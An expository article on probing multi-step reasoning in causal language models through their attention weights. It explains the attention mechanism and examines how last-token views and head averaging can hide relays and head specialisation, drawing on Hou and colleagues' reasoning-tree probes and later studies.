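# Using attention patterns to probe multi-step reasoning in causal language models

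## Attention matrices, reasoning trees and the need to reduce

A causal language model, such as those behind today's chatbots, is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. A mechanism called attention gives each position in the text a set of weights over itself and the earlier positions, and anyone who can run the model can save and inspect those weights. Researchers have used them to study whether a model that correctly answers a multi-step question goes through the steps or reproduces an answer it memorised in training, which can't be answered from accuracy scores alone. Hou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, tried to answer this by recovering the steps from the attention weights of GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B. Both models are small and old by current standards, but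 even they produce millions of weights for a prompt of a hundred words or so, and newer models produce more. Such studies therefore begin by discarding or merging nearly all the weights, and the choice of what to keep affects what they can find.

### How attention works

A model splits text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. This design comes from the Transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. Each layer has two main parts: attention, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward network, which then transforms the vector at each position separately. Each part adds its result to the vector it received, so after many layers the vector at position 40 still holds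 some information about token 40, along with information that attention has moved there from other positions.

The unit of attention is the head. From each token's vector a head computes three shorter vectors, the query, the key and the value. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, compares this to a memory with addresses: the query is a request, the key an address and the value the content stored there. The head scores one position's query against the keys of all the positions it may draw on, converts the scores into weights, and returns the weighted average of the values. With the restriction to earlier positions written in, the formula is

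$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}+M\right)V$$

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, one row per token. The entry of $QK^{\top}$ in row i and column j is the dot product of query i with key j, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. The number $d_k$ is the length of a key. Dividing by its square root stops the scores from growing with that length; Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would push the softmax into a region where the model barely learns. The softmax itself turns each row of scores $s_{i1}, s_{i2}, \dots$ into positive shares that sum to 1:

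$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}$$

These shares are the attention weights, and the square table of them is the head's attention matrix. The entry in row i and column j is the weight that position i places on position j.

The term M, the causal mask, is what makes the model causal. As *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) sets it out, the mask adds zero to a score when j is at or before i and minus infinity when j comes after i. Since $e^{-\infty}$ is zero, later tokens get a weight of exactly zero. Take a text of three tokens and suppose the second token's scores are 2, 1 and 0. Without the mask its weights would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With the mask they are 0.73, 0.27 and 0, because the two permitted tokens divide the whole share between them. If the third token's scores are 0, 1 and 2, the complete matrix is

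$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.73&0.27&0\\0.09&0.24&0.67\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix is lower triangular, meaning every entry above the diagonal is zero, and each row sums to 1. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) derives both properties from the mask and the softmax for decoder-only Transformers, the dominant type of language model. The first row is always 1 followed by zeros, since the first token can attend only to itself. Columns need not sum to 1. The first column above sums to 1.82 and the last to 0.67, and in a long text a single early token can receive a large share of the attention from almost every row.

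A layer runs many heads in parallel, and each learns its own way of computing queries, keys and values. The 2017 Transformer had eight heads per layer, while Meta's LLaMA-7B (2023) has 32 in each of its 32 layers. Different heads produce different matrices. *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (2026) shows this for Qwen3-8B on a logic puzzle. In some heads, nearly all the weight lies on the diagonal, so each token attends almost only to itself. Others show a vertical line because many positions attend to the same token, and others link a repeated phrase to its earlier occurrence.

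### Steps inside the model and steps in writing

A forward pass is one run of the input through all the model's layers, and it produces one new token. A model can do several steps of reasoning within a single pass, or it can write the steps out as a chain of thought. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the mechanisms of multi-step reasoning, calls these implicit and explicit reasoning. One example question, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is "Which element has the atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died?" A model that reasons implicitly has to get to 86, and from there to radon, before it writes anything. A model that uses a chain of thought writes "86" first, and that token becomes part of the input for later passes.

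A model's depth limits how much reasoning it can do in one forward pass. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on artificial two-, three- and four-step questions. The number of layers the models needed grew linearly with the number of steps, and the amount of training data they needed grew exponentially. Writing out intermediate steps gets around the depth limit because each written token gives the model another pass through all its layers. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures this limit as the length of the longest computation a model can do without an interpretable intermediate step, such as a written one.

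The number of steps that models can reason through without writing them down has grown quickly. In January 2026 Redwood Research found that Gemini 3 Pro, answering at once, got 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions right. In September Subramani gave two OpenAI models 24 prompts, most of them multi-step questions, with written reasoning switched off, and judged that GPT-6 Astra could manage roughly four or five steps and GPT-5.6 Sol two or three. The test was informal and used questions Subramani wrote, but the gaps were wide. One question required recalling which inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, counting the letters in his surname, and naming the chemical element with that atomic number. Astra was right every time and Sol 30% of the time. Implicit reasoning is therefore no longer confined to small models on toy tasks, and written text is a less complete record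 of a model's reasoning than it used to be.

When a model reasons implicitly and answers at once, whatever attention can reveal about its reasoning is in the matrices for the prompt. When it writes out its reasoning first, each new token adds a row to every matrix and can attend to the model's own earlier sentences as well as to the question. Hou and colleagues studied only the implicit case, and all their tasks have single-token answers.

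### Reasoning trees and three tasks

Checking whether a model goes through the right steps requires a description of those steps. Hou and colleagues start from a question and a list of statements, some of which may be useless for answering it. The reasoning tree is a graph that shows which statements the answer requires and the order in which they combine. A statement's height is its level in that tree, starting at 0 for the statements used first and increasing by one with each step. In all three of their tasks, the tree can have several statements at height 0 but has only one at each height above that.

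The simplest task is to find the k-th smallest of 16 numbers in random order. Each number is one token and counts as one statement. For k = 3, the three smallest numbers are the leaves of the tree and the third smallest is its root, so the model must pick out the three smallest and then choose the largest of those. GPT-2 scored zero before fine-tuning. Hou and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy for each k from 1 to 8 on 980,000 generated lists, and accuracy then ranged from 91% to over 99%.

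ProofWriter is a set of small logic puzzles in English. The model receives facts and rules and must say whether another sentence is true or false. One puzzle, with 17 statements, contains the fact "Erin is cold" and the rules "If someone is cold then they are rough" and "If someone is rough then they are white", and the question is whether Erin is white. The dataset's tree puts the fact at height 0, the first rule at height 1 and the second at height 2. But a model could reach the same answer through a different tree, by first merging the two rules into a rule that cold people are white and then applying it to Erin. The dataset doesn't show which route a model takes, so Hou and colleagues kept only puzzles with trees of depth 0 or 1, about 70% of the data. This makes the labels less ambiguous, but the ProofWriter results then cover at most one combining step, which limits what they can show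 about multi-step reasoning.

The third task comes from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a collection of multiple-choice questions from middle-school science exams. ARC has no reasoning trees, so they used about 1,000 questions that other researchers had annotated with them. This time they included trees of depth 2. With four worked examples in the prompt, LLaMA-7B, which they used for both language tasks, answered about 56% of the science questions correctly, compared with 86% to 95% on ProofWriter puzzles of depth 1. Their method assumes that the model is reasonably good at the task, which is questionable for LLaMA-7B on ARC.

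A probe connects the trees to the attention weights. It is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from a model's internal quantities. If the prediction succeeds, the quantities contain information about the property. Hou and colleagues use their probe to predict whether each statement belongs to the tree and, if it does, at what height. They chose a nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores labelled examples and gives a new case the most common label among the stored cases most like it. They kept the classifier simple because a powerful one could learn to solve the puzzle by itself, and its success would then not be evidence about the language model. Their probe recovered much of the tree in many cases.

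Hou and colleagues train their probe on the language model's attention weights, but "attention probe" now often means something else. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), for example, it is a classifier that takes the model's activation vectors as input and uses its own small attention mechanism to weight the positions.

### From ten million weights to a few hundred

With L layers, H heads and T tokens there are L × H × T² attention weights. For LLaMA-7B and a prompt of 100 tokens, that is 32 × 32 × 100 × 100, or 10.24 million. The causal mask fixes nearly half of them at zero, leaving more than five million that vary from prompt to prompt. A nearest-neighbour probe measures similarity across all of its inputs, and with only a thousand annotated science questions and millions of mostly irrelevant inputs, that similarity would be close to meaningless. Hou and colleagues considered it impossible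 to probe the full set directly.

They reduced the full set of attention matrices to a smaller summary in stages, three of which account for most of the shrinkage. They kept only the row of the last input token, since the model predicts the answer from that position. They averaged over the heads in each layer. For the two language tasks, they also merged the tokens of each statement into one unit and the tokens of the question into another.

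| What remains | Size | LLaMA-7B, 100 tokens, 8 statements and a question |
|---|---|---|
| All attention matrices | L × H × T² | 10,240,000 |
| Last token's row only | L × H × T | 102,400 |
| Heads averaged | L × T | 3,200 |
| Tokens merged into statements | L × (statements + 1) | 288 |

One number now replaces more than 35,000 attention weights. The number-sorting task needs much less reduction. GPT-2 has 12 layers of 12 heads, so a list of 16 one-token numbers gives 36,864 weights, which the first two reductions cut to 192.

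Newer models can produce more or fewer attention weights. A written chain of thought of 5,000 tokens would take a model of LLaMA-7B's shape from 10.24 million weights to 25.6 billion. But many recent models use softmax attention in only some of their layers. The rest use linear attention, which needs less computation because it carries a compressed running state forward, and which produces no such matrix. According to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026), the Qwen3.5 models have 40, 48 or 60 layers, of which only 10, 12 and 15 use full attention. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that the linear layers in such hybrids help build the query that a softmax layer then uses, so the softmax matrix shows which tokens the query attended to but not how the query was formed. Looped models run the same layers more than once for each token, which increases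 the number of matrices. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka describes one, Nanbeige4.2-3B, that sends its input through 22 layers twice and so produces 44 layers' worth of matrices.

A case small enough to check by hand helps in seeing what each reduction does. The following one is invented. A prompt has six tokens: token 1 is a start token that carries no content, tokens 2 and 3 make up statement S1, tokens 4 and 5 make up statement S2, and token 6 is the last, from which the model predicts its answer. One layer has two heads, and their matrices have these last rows:

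| | Token 1 (start) | Token 2 (S1) | Token 3 (S1) | Token 4 (S2) | Token 5 (S2) | Token 6 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Head 2 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

Each row sums to 1. Among the content tokens, head 1 attends mainly to token 3, which is in S1, and head 2 attends mainly to token 5, which is in S2. Both heads put the most weight on the start token, which is in neither statement. Real models often do the same, and researchers call a token that draws weight this way an attention sink.

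## Keeping only the last token's attention

The table of last rows for the six-token prompt is already a last-token view. This reduction keeps the final input token's row from every attention matrix and discards all the other rows. For a prompt of T tokens, head h in layer l contributes T numbers,

$$A^{(l,h)}_{T1},\ A^{(l,h)}_{T2},\ \dots,\ A^{(l,h)}_{TT}$$

which sum to 1.

The argument for keeping only the last token's row is that a causal model predicts the next token only from the top-layer vector at the final position. Dropping the other rows therefore loses nothing in the top layer, or in a model with a single layer. In lower layers, the other rows change the vectors at other positions, and the final position may attend to those positions in higher layers. The last row therefore shows where the final position got its information in each layer, but not how that information got there.

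Some tasks come close to the ideal case. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) studied mental arithmetic, where a model must give the result immediately. They prevented input-specific computation in the initial layers, let information move between positions only in the next few layers, and forced all remaining computation to happen at the last token. Accuracy stayed high on a wide variety of arithmetic tasks. When a model can work like this, the last rows of the attention matrices in those few middle layers contain most of what attention contributes.

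### How a relay disappears

Take the same six tokens as before, but a different invented model, which has two layers of one head each. Three of its rows are:

| | Token 1 (start) | Token 2 (S1) | Token 3 (S1) | Token 4 (S2) | Token 5 (S2) | Token 6 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, row of token 5 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Layer 1, row of token 6 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
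| Layer 2, row of token 6 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

The last-token view keeps only the two rows of token 6, so it misses the first step of an indirect path from S1 to the answer. In layer 1, token 5 attends to token 3 in S1 with weight 0.60, and in layer 2, token 6 attends to token 5 with weight 0.60. The path has weight 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, 18 times the direct weight of 0.02. In the rows of token 6, S1 gets only 0.04 in layer 1 and 0.03 in layer 2, while S2 gets 0.64 in layer 2, so a reader who saw only these rows would conclude that the model answered from S2 and hardly used S1.

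If we swap two numbers in the first row, so that token 5 gives 0.60 to itself and 0.10 to token 3, the path from S1 shrinks to 0.06, but the last token's attention does not change. That attention alone therefore cannot distinguish a model that combined the two statements from a model that mostly ignored one of them.

The 0.36 does not measure a share of the answer. Each layer adds its attention output to a vector that already holds other content, and the feed-forward network then transforms that vector. A large weight on a small value vector also has little effect. Attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers, recovers paths like this one, but its scores have the same limitation.

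Relays of this kind could matter for the reasoning trees. In the ProofWriter puzzle about Erin, a model that merges the two rules before applying them to her could do so at the position of whichever rule comes later. It could even do this before it reads the question, because Hou and colleagues put the question after the statements. The last token would then need to attend to only one of the two rules.

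*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found evidence that a model answering two-step questions passes an intermediate result from one token position to another. Each question names an entity and then two relations, as in "Mozart's mother's birthplace", so the model has to find a bridge entity, here the mother, to reach the answer. By layer 5, the bridge entity already had a high probability at the position of the first relation. In later layers, the final answer became more probable at the position of the second relation. A large attention weight from the last token to "mother" would look like attention to a relation, although the useful content at that position was a person's name.

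### The 2023 comparison with the full matrices

Hou and colleagues cite earlier research to support keeping only the last token's attention, and in an appendix they compare it with the full attention matrices for GPT-2 fine-tuned on the number-sorting task. They used k = 2, where two numbers matter, and altered the test lists so that these numbers were always at positions 8 and 12, with the answer at 12. They removed 40% of the heads, averaged the rest, and plotted the attention of every position. In the bottom layers most positions attended to the two key numbers, and in the top layers most attended to the answer. The last token's attention had shown the same order, so they concluded that analysing it was as reasonable as analysing the full matrices.

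This is weak support. The comparison is by eye, for one value of k, on the simplest of the three tasks, and there is no probing score for the full matrices. Computing one would have been feasible, since with heads averaged, GPT-2's matrices for a 16-token list have only 1,632 unmasked entries. The lists also had to be altered, because on ordinary lists, where the key numbers can appear anywhere, the averaged attention was spread evenly.

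Hou and colleagues also removed the heads whose attention concentrated on particular positions regardless of the numbers there. They had some reason to, since GPT-2's accuracy hardly fell without those heads. But a head that passes content from one fixed position to another also fits that description, so the filter could have removed such heads before anyone looked for them.

Even taken at face value, the plots don't rule out relays. If most positions attend to the key numbers, most positions may hold information about them, and the last token could collect it from any of these positions. The agreement between the rows shows that the last token's attention is typical, but not that it is sufficient. They could have tested sufficiency by blocking the last token from attending to the other positions.

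### A small model that stores results elsewhere

The clearest counterexample comes from a model small enough to analyze in detail. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer with one head per layer to find paths in 16-node trees. The prompt lists the tree's edges, then a goal node and the root, and the model writes the path from the root to the goal, choosing each next node in a single forward pass. It found the correct path in 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees.

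The model works backwards from the goal. In layer 1, its head copies each edge's source node into the position of the edge's target node. After this layer, a linear probe could recover the whole edge from the target's position with an F1 score (an accuracy measure from 0 to 1) of 1.00, up from 0.11 before it. Layer 1 also copies the goal to the final position. From layer 2 on, the head at the final position finds the edge leading into the current node and copies that edge's source, moving one level up the tree per layer. With six layers, the model can climb at most five edges.

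For paths this short, the last token's attention rows closely follow the climb, one edge per layer. But the last token attends to an edge's target to fetch the source that layer 1 copied there, so an observer who didn't know about the copying would credit the target instead of the source.

For longer paths, the model also uses positions with nothing useful left in them, such as commas, which Brinkmann and colleagues call register tokens. The final position climbs from the goal, while each register climbs from some other node, chosen before the goal appears in the prompt. Suppose the final position has computed B → C → G and a register holds A → E → B. In the last layers, the final position copies the register's piece and joins the two at B to get A → E → B → C → G. Keeping only the last token's attention leaves out the steps from A to E and from E to B, and shows instead a weight on a comma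 that looks like noise.

Brinkmann and colleagues used a linear probe to recover the stored pieces from the register positions after layer 4, with an F1 score of 0.93. To test whether these pieces matter, they replaced the registers' activations with those from a different tree. This had no effect on paths of up to four edges, a minimal effect at five, and a significant one beyond that. On long paths, the model also had a fallback that favoured child nodes with children of their own.

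They leave open whether large language models work the same way. Their model's input was abstract symbols, and their analysis covers only edge lists that run from the leaves up to the root. Hou and colleagues' trees were at most two levels deep, and their models had 12 and 32 layers, so there was no comparable need to split a climb into pieces. The copying in layer 1 is harder to dismiss, because it happened regardless of path length and is the same relay as in the two-layer case above.

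### The answer token after written reasoning

When a model reasons in writing, the last-token view is the attention row of the token that produces the answer. Written steps build on one another, so relays are likely here too. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) describes small two-layer models that solve graph problems through a chain of "continuous thoughts", which are vectors rather than words. When these models predicted the answer, about half of the first-layer attention went to the last thought. That thought should contain everything the answer needs, so corrupting the earlier ones at that point is not expected to change the answer. The answer token's row therefore makes the earlier thoughts look dispensable, even though the model needed each one to build the next.

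For ordinary text, researchers usually add up the attention that falls on each region. Basu and Chakraborty (2026) did this in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* for R1-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. On 15 school maths problems, the final answer token gave 29% of its attention to the chain of thought and 71% to the question. In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) found nearly the opposite for the same model and two related models on harder maths problems. The question received relatively little attention, the reasoning much more, and the answer's own earlier tokens the most.

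Basu and Chakraborty used the attention row of one token, while Zhang and colleagues averaged the rows of every token in the answer. The choice matters for long answers because, in certain middle-layer heads, attention moves along the reasoning from beginning to end as the model writes its answer, and a single row captures only one point of that movement. Length also matters, because a head that spread its attention evenly over a 100-token question and 900 tokens of reasoning would give the reasoning 90% without selecting anything. Zhang and colleagues found early-layer heads that behaved much like this.

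### Shuffled sentences as a control

Basu and Chakraborty introduced a control to separate attention to the content of the reasoning from attention to the region where it stands. They measured attention from the final answer token to the chain of thought, shuffled the chain's sentences at random, and measured again. A large gap between the two would mean that the model responds to what the sentences say in order. A small gap would mean that it attends to that part of the text whatever is in it. They ran this on three models and five tasks with 50 examples each, and set the dividing line at 7 percentage points. The gaps, in points, were:

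| Task | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 distilled (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | 3 | 11 | 19 |
| Science exams (ARC) | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Commonsense questions | 3 | 15 | 8 |
| School maths | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Medical exams | 2 | 5 | 3 |

The smallest model never reaches the threshold, and the two larger ones reach it on every task except the medical exams. This pattern is plausible, but the threshold is doubtful. Basu and Chakraborty say it follows a natural break in the distribution, yet the gaps include 5, 6, 7 and 8, with no break there. It is also unclear what they are measuring. They call it an "attention drop", and one of the values behind the table is −2%, whereas a plain share of attention can't be negative.

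They also conclude that the 29% in R1-Qwen-1.5B was mostly attention to the region. However, they did not run the control on that model, and on school maths the control on the 7B model, the closest one they tested, indicated attention to content instead.

A more basic difficulty is that shuffling the lines of a chain of thought preserves their content. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) shuffled the lines of chains of thought from three models and had each model answer immediately from its own shuffled chain. On competition maths, accuracy changed by at most one point. On graduate-level science questions the largest drop was about 2.5 points, and on programming problems the drops ranged from 2 to 10. Without the chains, accuracy on the maths problems fell to between 0 and 4%, so the models were using them. A model that can extract an answer equally well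 from ordered and shuffled lines need not attend to them differently, so a gap in attention near zero does not show that the model ignored the content.

Basu and Chakraborty's own results also suggest this. Qwen3-0.6B had a gap of 0 on school maths, but deleting a single step of its reasoning changed its answer about 55% of the time. A control that put different content in the same place would be more informative. When Chen and colleagues replaced every word of a chain with one drawn at random from the chain's vocabulary, maths accuracy dropped to about 3% or less.

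### Cutting the steps that get little attention

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *FROST*, used the last token's attention to train models to skip reasoning steps that receive little of it. They first plotted attention heatmaps for Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning on one school maths question. Attention was close to uniform across tokens in the shallow layers and concentrated on a few tokens in deeper layers. They then added up the attention each reasoning step received from the marker that closes the reasoning. A few steps received a lot and many received almost none, especially in layers 30 and 40. The steps that received almost none were often repetition or self-checking.

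To suppress such steps, Luo and colleagues fine-tuned the models with a softmax that has an extra 1 in its denominator. If a head could attend to only two tokens, each with a score of −3, the ordinary softmax would give each a weight of 0.5. The extra 1 reduces each weight to about 0.05, so a head can give almost no weight to any token. On four sets of maths problems, Phi-4-Reasoning's average accuracy rose from 44.7% to 51.7%, and its average response shrank from 1,414 tokens to 450. The same fine-tuning with the ordinary softmax made responses longer and accuracy slightly lower, which suggests that the altered attention caused both changes.

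This is better evidence than a heatmap of one question, but it is about a retrained model, which may not need steps that the original relied on. Luo and colleagues also asked three computer science students to judge the steps that the trained models had dropped, and the students rated 92% of them unimportant. The other 8% were mostly long, repetitive checks that ended in something essential, such as a key equation, and dropping them significantly reduced accuracy.

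A trace in *FROST* suggests how a step can matter yet get little attention from the last token. Working on a contest problem about a walk and a coffee stop, Phi-4-Reasoning writes down two equations near the start, spends sixteen passages mostly on checking, and then writes the equations out again before solving them. The last reasoning token can attend to the second copy and not at all to the first. A matrix that links every sentence to the earlier ones can keep the connection between the two copies.

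## Averaging or selecting attention heads

The last-token view still leaves one row of attention weights per head, or 1,024 rows per prompt in LLaMA-7B. Hou and colleagues reduced these to one row per layer by averaging over the heads for simplicity, as earlier attention studies had. Averaging loses little if the heads in a layer do similar things. If they do different things, it may be better to keep only a few heads, but that requires choosing which ones.

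### Ways of combining heads

Mean pooling gives every head in a layer the same weight. For a layer l with H heads,

$$\bar A^{(l)}_{ij}=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}A^{(l,h)}_{ij}$$

Max pooling keeps the largest weight that any head places on a token:

$$\hat A^{(l)}_{ij}=\max_{h}A^{(l,h)}_{ij}$$

Weighted pooling lets some heads count for more than others:

$$\tilde A^{(l)}_{ij}=\sum_{h=1}^{H}w_h A^{(l,h)}_{ij},\qquad w_h\ge 0,\quad \sum_h w_h=1$$

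Mean pooling is the case where every $w_h$ is 1/H. Selecting heads is the case where a chosen few share the weight and all others get zero, although selected heads often come from several layers. On the two heads of the six-token example, the methods give these last rows:

| | Token 1 (start) | Token 2 (S1) | Token 3 (S1) | Token 4 (S2) | Token 5 (S2) | Token 6 (last) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
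| Head 1 alone | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Head 2 alone | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Mean | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.185 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.035 | 1.00 |
| Max | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 1.40 |
| Weighted, 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.59 | 0.038 | 0.251 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.041 | 1.00 |

Many different pairs of heads have the same mean. Two identical heads, each with the row 0.65, 0.03, 0.185, 0.02, 0.08, 0.035, would give the mean row in the table, and both would attend to both statements, with 0.215 on S1 and 0.10 on S2. In the actual example, head 1 has 0.40 on S1 and 0.05 on S2, while head 2 has 0.03 on S1 and 0.15 on S2. The mean row doesn't show that head 1 attends more to S1 than to S2, while head 2 does the opposite.

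Max pooling does slightly better here. A max row sums to 1 only if all the heads have the same row. This total is 1.40, so the two heads differ, but the max row doesn't show how. It would be the same if one head had the row 0.40, 0.05, 0.35, 0.02, 0.13, 0.05, and so attended to both statements, while the other had 0.80, 0.04, 0.04, 0.02, 0.05, 0.05, and so attended mostly to the start token.

This matters for reasoning because a two-step question requires the model to bring two statements together, and the pooled row can't show whether one head did this or two heads each fetched one statement. Nor do heads that attend to the same token necessarily take the same thing from it. A survey by Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), *Attention Heads of Large Language Models*, sets out the arithmetic. Each head multiplies what it reads by its own value and output matrices. If $W^{(h)}$ is the product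 of these two matrices and $x_j$ is the vector at position j, the layer adds to position i

$$\sum_h\sum_j A^{(l,h)}_{ij}\,x_jW^{(h)}$$

If every head had the same W, this would equal $H\sum_j \bar A^{(l)}_{ij}\,x_jW$, and the mean weights would describe the layer's output exactly. Trained heads have different matrices, so the mean weights are only a rough guide to the output.

### Four kinds of head in a logic puzzle

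Zheng and colleagues sort the heads that other researchers have described into four stages: recalling knowledge, identifying what matters in the prompt, reasoning, and preparing the output. They based the stages on an analogy with human problem solving, so the stages are more a convenient way to classify heads than a finding about models. Experiments that interfere with individual heads give better evidence that heads specialise.

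*A Implies B* (2024) reports such experiments on Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B. Each puzzle has two rules ("A or B implies C" and "D implies E"), three facts (A is true, B is false, D is true) and a question, such as the truth value of C. After a few worked examples, the model writes a short proof that starts with the relevant fact, here "A is true". The paper studies how the model chooses the first token of the proof, because by then it must have found the right rule and fact.

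They used activation patching, which means running a model on one prompt while replacing some of its internal values with those from a run on another prompt. Changing the question from C to E changes the first token of the proof from A to D and leaves the rules and facts alone. If the researchers insert one head's output from the E run into the C run and the model shifts towards D, then that head carries information that depends on the question. They scored the shift as

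$$\text{score}=\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}-\Delta_{\text{original}}}{\Delta_{\text{altered}}-\Delta_{\text{original}}}$$

where Δ is the model's logit (its raw score before the softmax) for D minus its logit for A. If Δ were −4 on the original prompt, 4 on the altered prompt and −2 after patching, the score would be 2/8, or 0.25. A score of 0 means that patching the head changed nothing, and a score of 1 means that it did as much as changing the question.

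Patching a head's queries, keys and values separately then showed which part of the head depended on the question. Together with the attention weights, this gave four families of heads. In Gemma-2-9B they are as follows, with heads written as (layer, head) and attention shares that leave out the worked examples:

| Family | Typical head | Reading position | Where its attention goes | Heads in family | Score of the circuit without this family |
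|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locates the queried rule | (19,11) | The variable in the question | Over 85% on the conclusion of the right rule | 4 | −0.97 |
| Moves that information | (23,6) | The final colon | About 50% on the variable in the question | 3 | −0.40 |
| Processes facts | (26,12) | The final colon | About 60% on the right fact | 4 | 0.17 |
| Decides | (30,9) | The final colon | About 80% on the variable that starts the proof | 2 | −1.11 |

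The last column comes from a test of whether these 13 heads are enough. The researchers ran the model on one prompt but fixed every other head's output to its value on the prompt with the other question. On a scale where 1 is the untouched model and −1 is the model with all its heads frozen, the 13 heads scored 0.94. Leaving out any one family sharply lowered the score. The 13 heads are about 2% of the 672 in Gemma-2-9B. In Mistral-7B, 14 of 1,024 heads scored 0.98, and one of the 14 belonged to two families because it did different things at different positions.

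The 13 heads are enough only for the part of the computation that depends on the question, because the frozen heads still did whatever they do regardless of the question, such as recognising where sentences end. The researchers also used the same intervention, changing the question, to find the heads and to test them. Two further experiments are more independent. The first swapped the order of the two rules, which leaves the answer unchanged but should mislead a head that looks for the right rule. Patching in the swapped keys had its largest effect on the locating heads. The second swapped which of A and B is true, which affected the fact-processing heads but also a head outside the circuit.

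The circuit also shows how reductions can fail. The locating heads work at the position of the variable in the question, so looking only at the last token's attention misses them. For the moving head (23,6), patching the values mattered, but patching the queries or keys made little difference. Its attention row is therefore nearly the same whichever rule the question concerns, and pooling or selecting rows cannot reveal what information the head passes along.

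Averaging would obscure the other two families. Even if head (30,9) placed 0.80 of its attention on the right variable, it would add only 0.05 to the mean over its layer's 16 heads. Layer 24 contains both a moving head and a fact-processing head, so its mean row mixes two steps.

The evidence comes from easy puzzles that require applying one rule, and the researchers tested the two smaller models only on the version with "or". They analysed Gemma-2-27B less fully, but found the same four families of heads, plus heads that attended to the words "and" and "or". A three-layer model that they trained only on these puzzles mixed the steps together, so heads do not always specialise in this way.

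### Positional and symbolic heads

*Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (Urrutia, Sanchez Macias et al., 2026) distinguishes heads by how their attention weights respond when the input tokens change places. A positional head keeps its weights on the same positions, while a symbolic head's weights follow the tokens to their new positions. Telling the two apart therefore takes more than one prompt.

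Suppose a positional head and a symbolic head both have the row of head 1 in the six-token example, with 0.35 on position 3 and 0.03 on position 5, so they can't be told apart on this prompt. If tokens 3 and 5 swap places, the positional head still has 0.35 on position 3, while the symbolic head now has 0.35 on position 5. The mean of the two heads is then 0.19 on each position, which looks as if each head attends equally to both tokens.

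Urrutia and colleagues trained 12-layer models with one head per layer on two artificial tasks. In one, the model reads a number, jumps back that many places, and repeats this until it reaches a letter. In the other, the model jumps between letter pairs, where the second letter of each pair matches the first letter of the next. Accuracy reached its maximum only once the heads had become clearly positional or symbolic. The number task needed both kinds of head, and the letter task needed only symbolic heads.

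Most heads in Hou and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-2 focused either on particular positions or on numbers of a particular size. The position heads were of little use for lists in random order, where position is unrelated to the answer, and the researchers removed them before plotting the full matrices. Similar heads could be essential in the number task.

### Selecting heads by their attention

Patching every head takes a lot of compute, so some researchers select heads by their attention weights instead. One example is research on receiver heads, which concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences of a reasoning trace. Two other studies from 2026 use quite different selection rules.

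Nie, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *ATTNPO*, wanted to train models to leave out redundant reasoning steps. They worked with two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, which write out their reasoning and then a final solution. For each head, they scored a reasoning step s by the attention it received while the model wrote the solution:

$$S^{(l,h)}_{s}=\frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{m\in F}\sum_{n\in s}A^{(l,h)}_{mn}$$

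F is the set of solution tokens and |s| is the number of tokens in the step. If each of 100 solution tokens gives 0.10 of its attention to a 20-token step, the step scores 10/20, or 0.5. An 80-token step that gets twice as much attention, 0.20 from each solution token, scores only 20/80, or 0.25.

To find out which heads gave useful scores, Nie and colleagues took 300 maths questions that the 1.5B model nearly always answered correctly. Three other language models labelled each reasoning step as essential or redundant, and only labels on which all three agreed were kept. Nie and colleagues then counted how often each head scored the essential step higher across all pairs of one essential and one redundant step. Guessing would give 50%. The best head reached 95% in the smaller model and 96% in the larger, while most heads were at or below 50%. Combining several good heads helped a little,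 but adding more did nothing or made the ranking worse. This is direct evidence against averaging all heads to rank reasoning steps.

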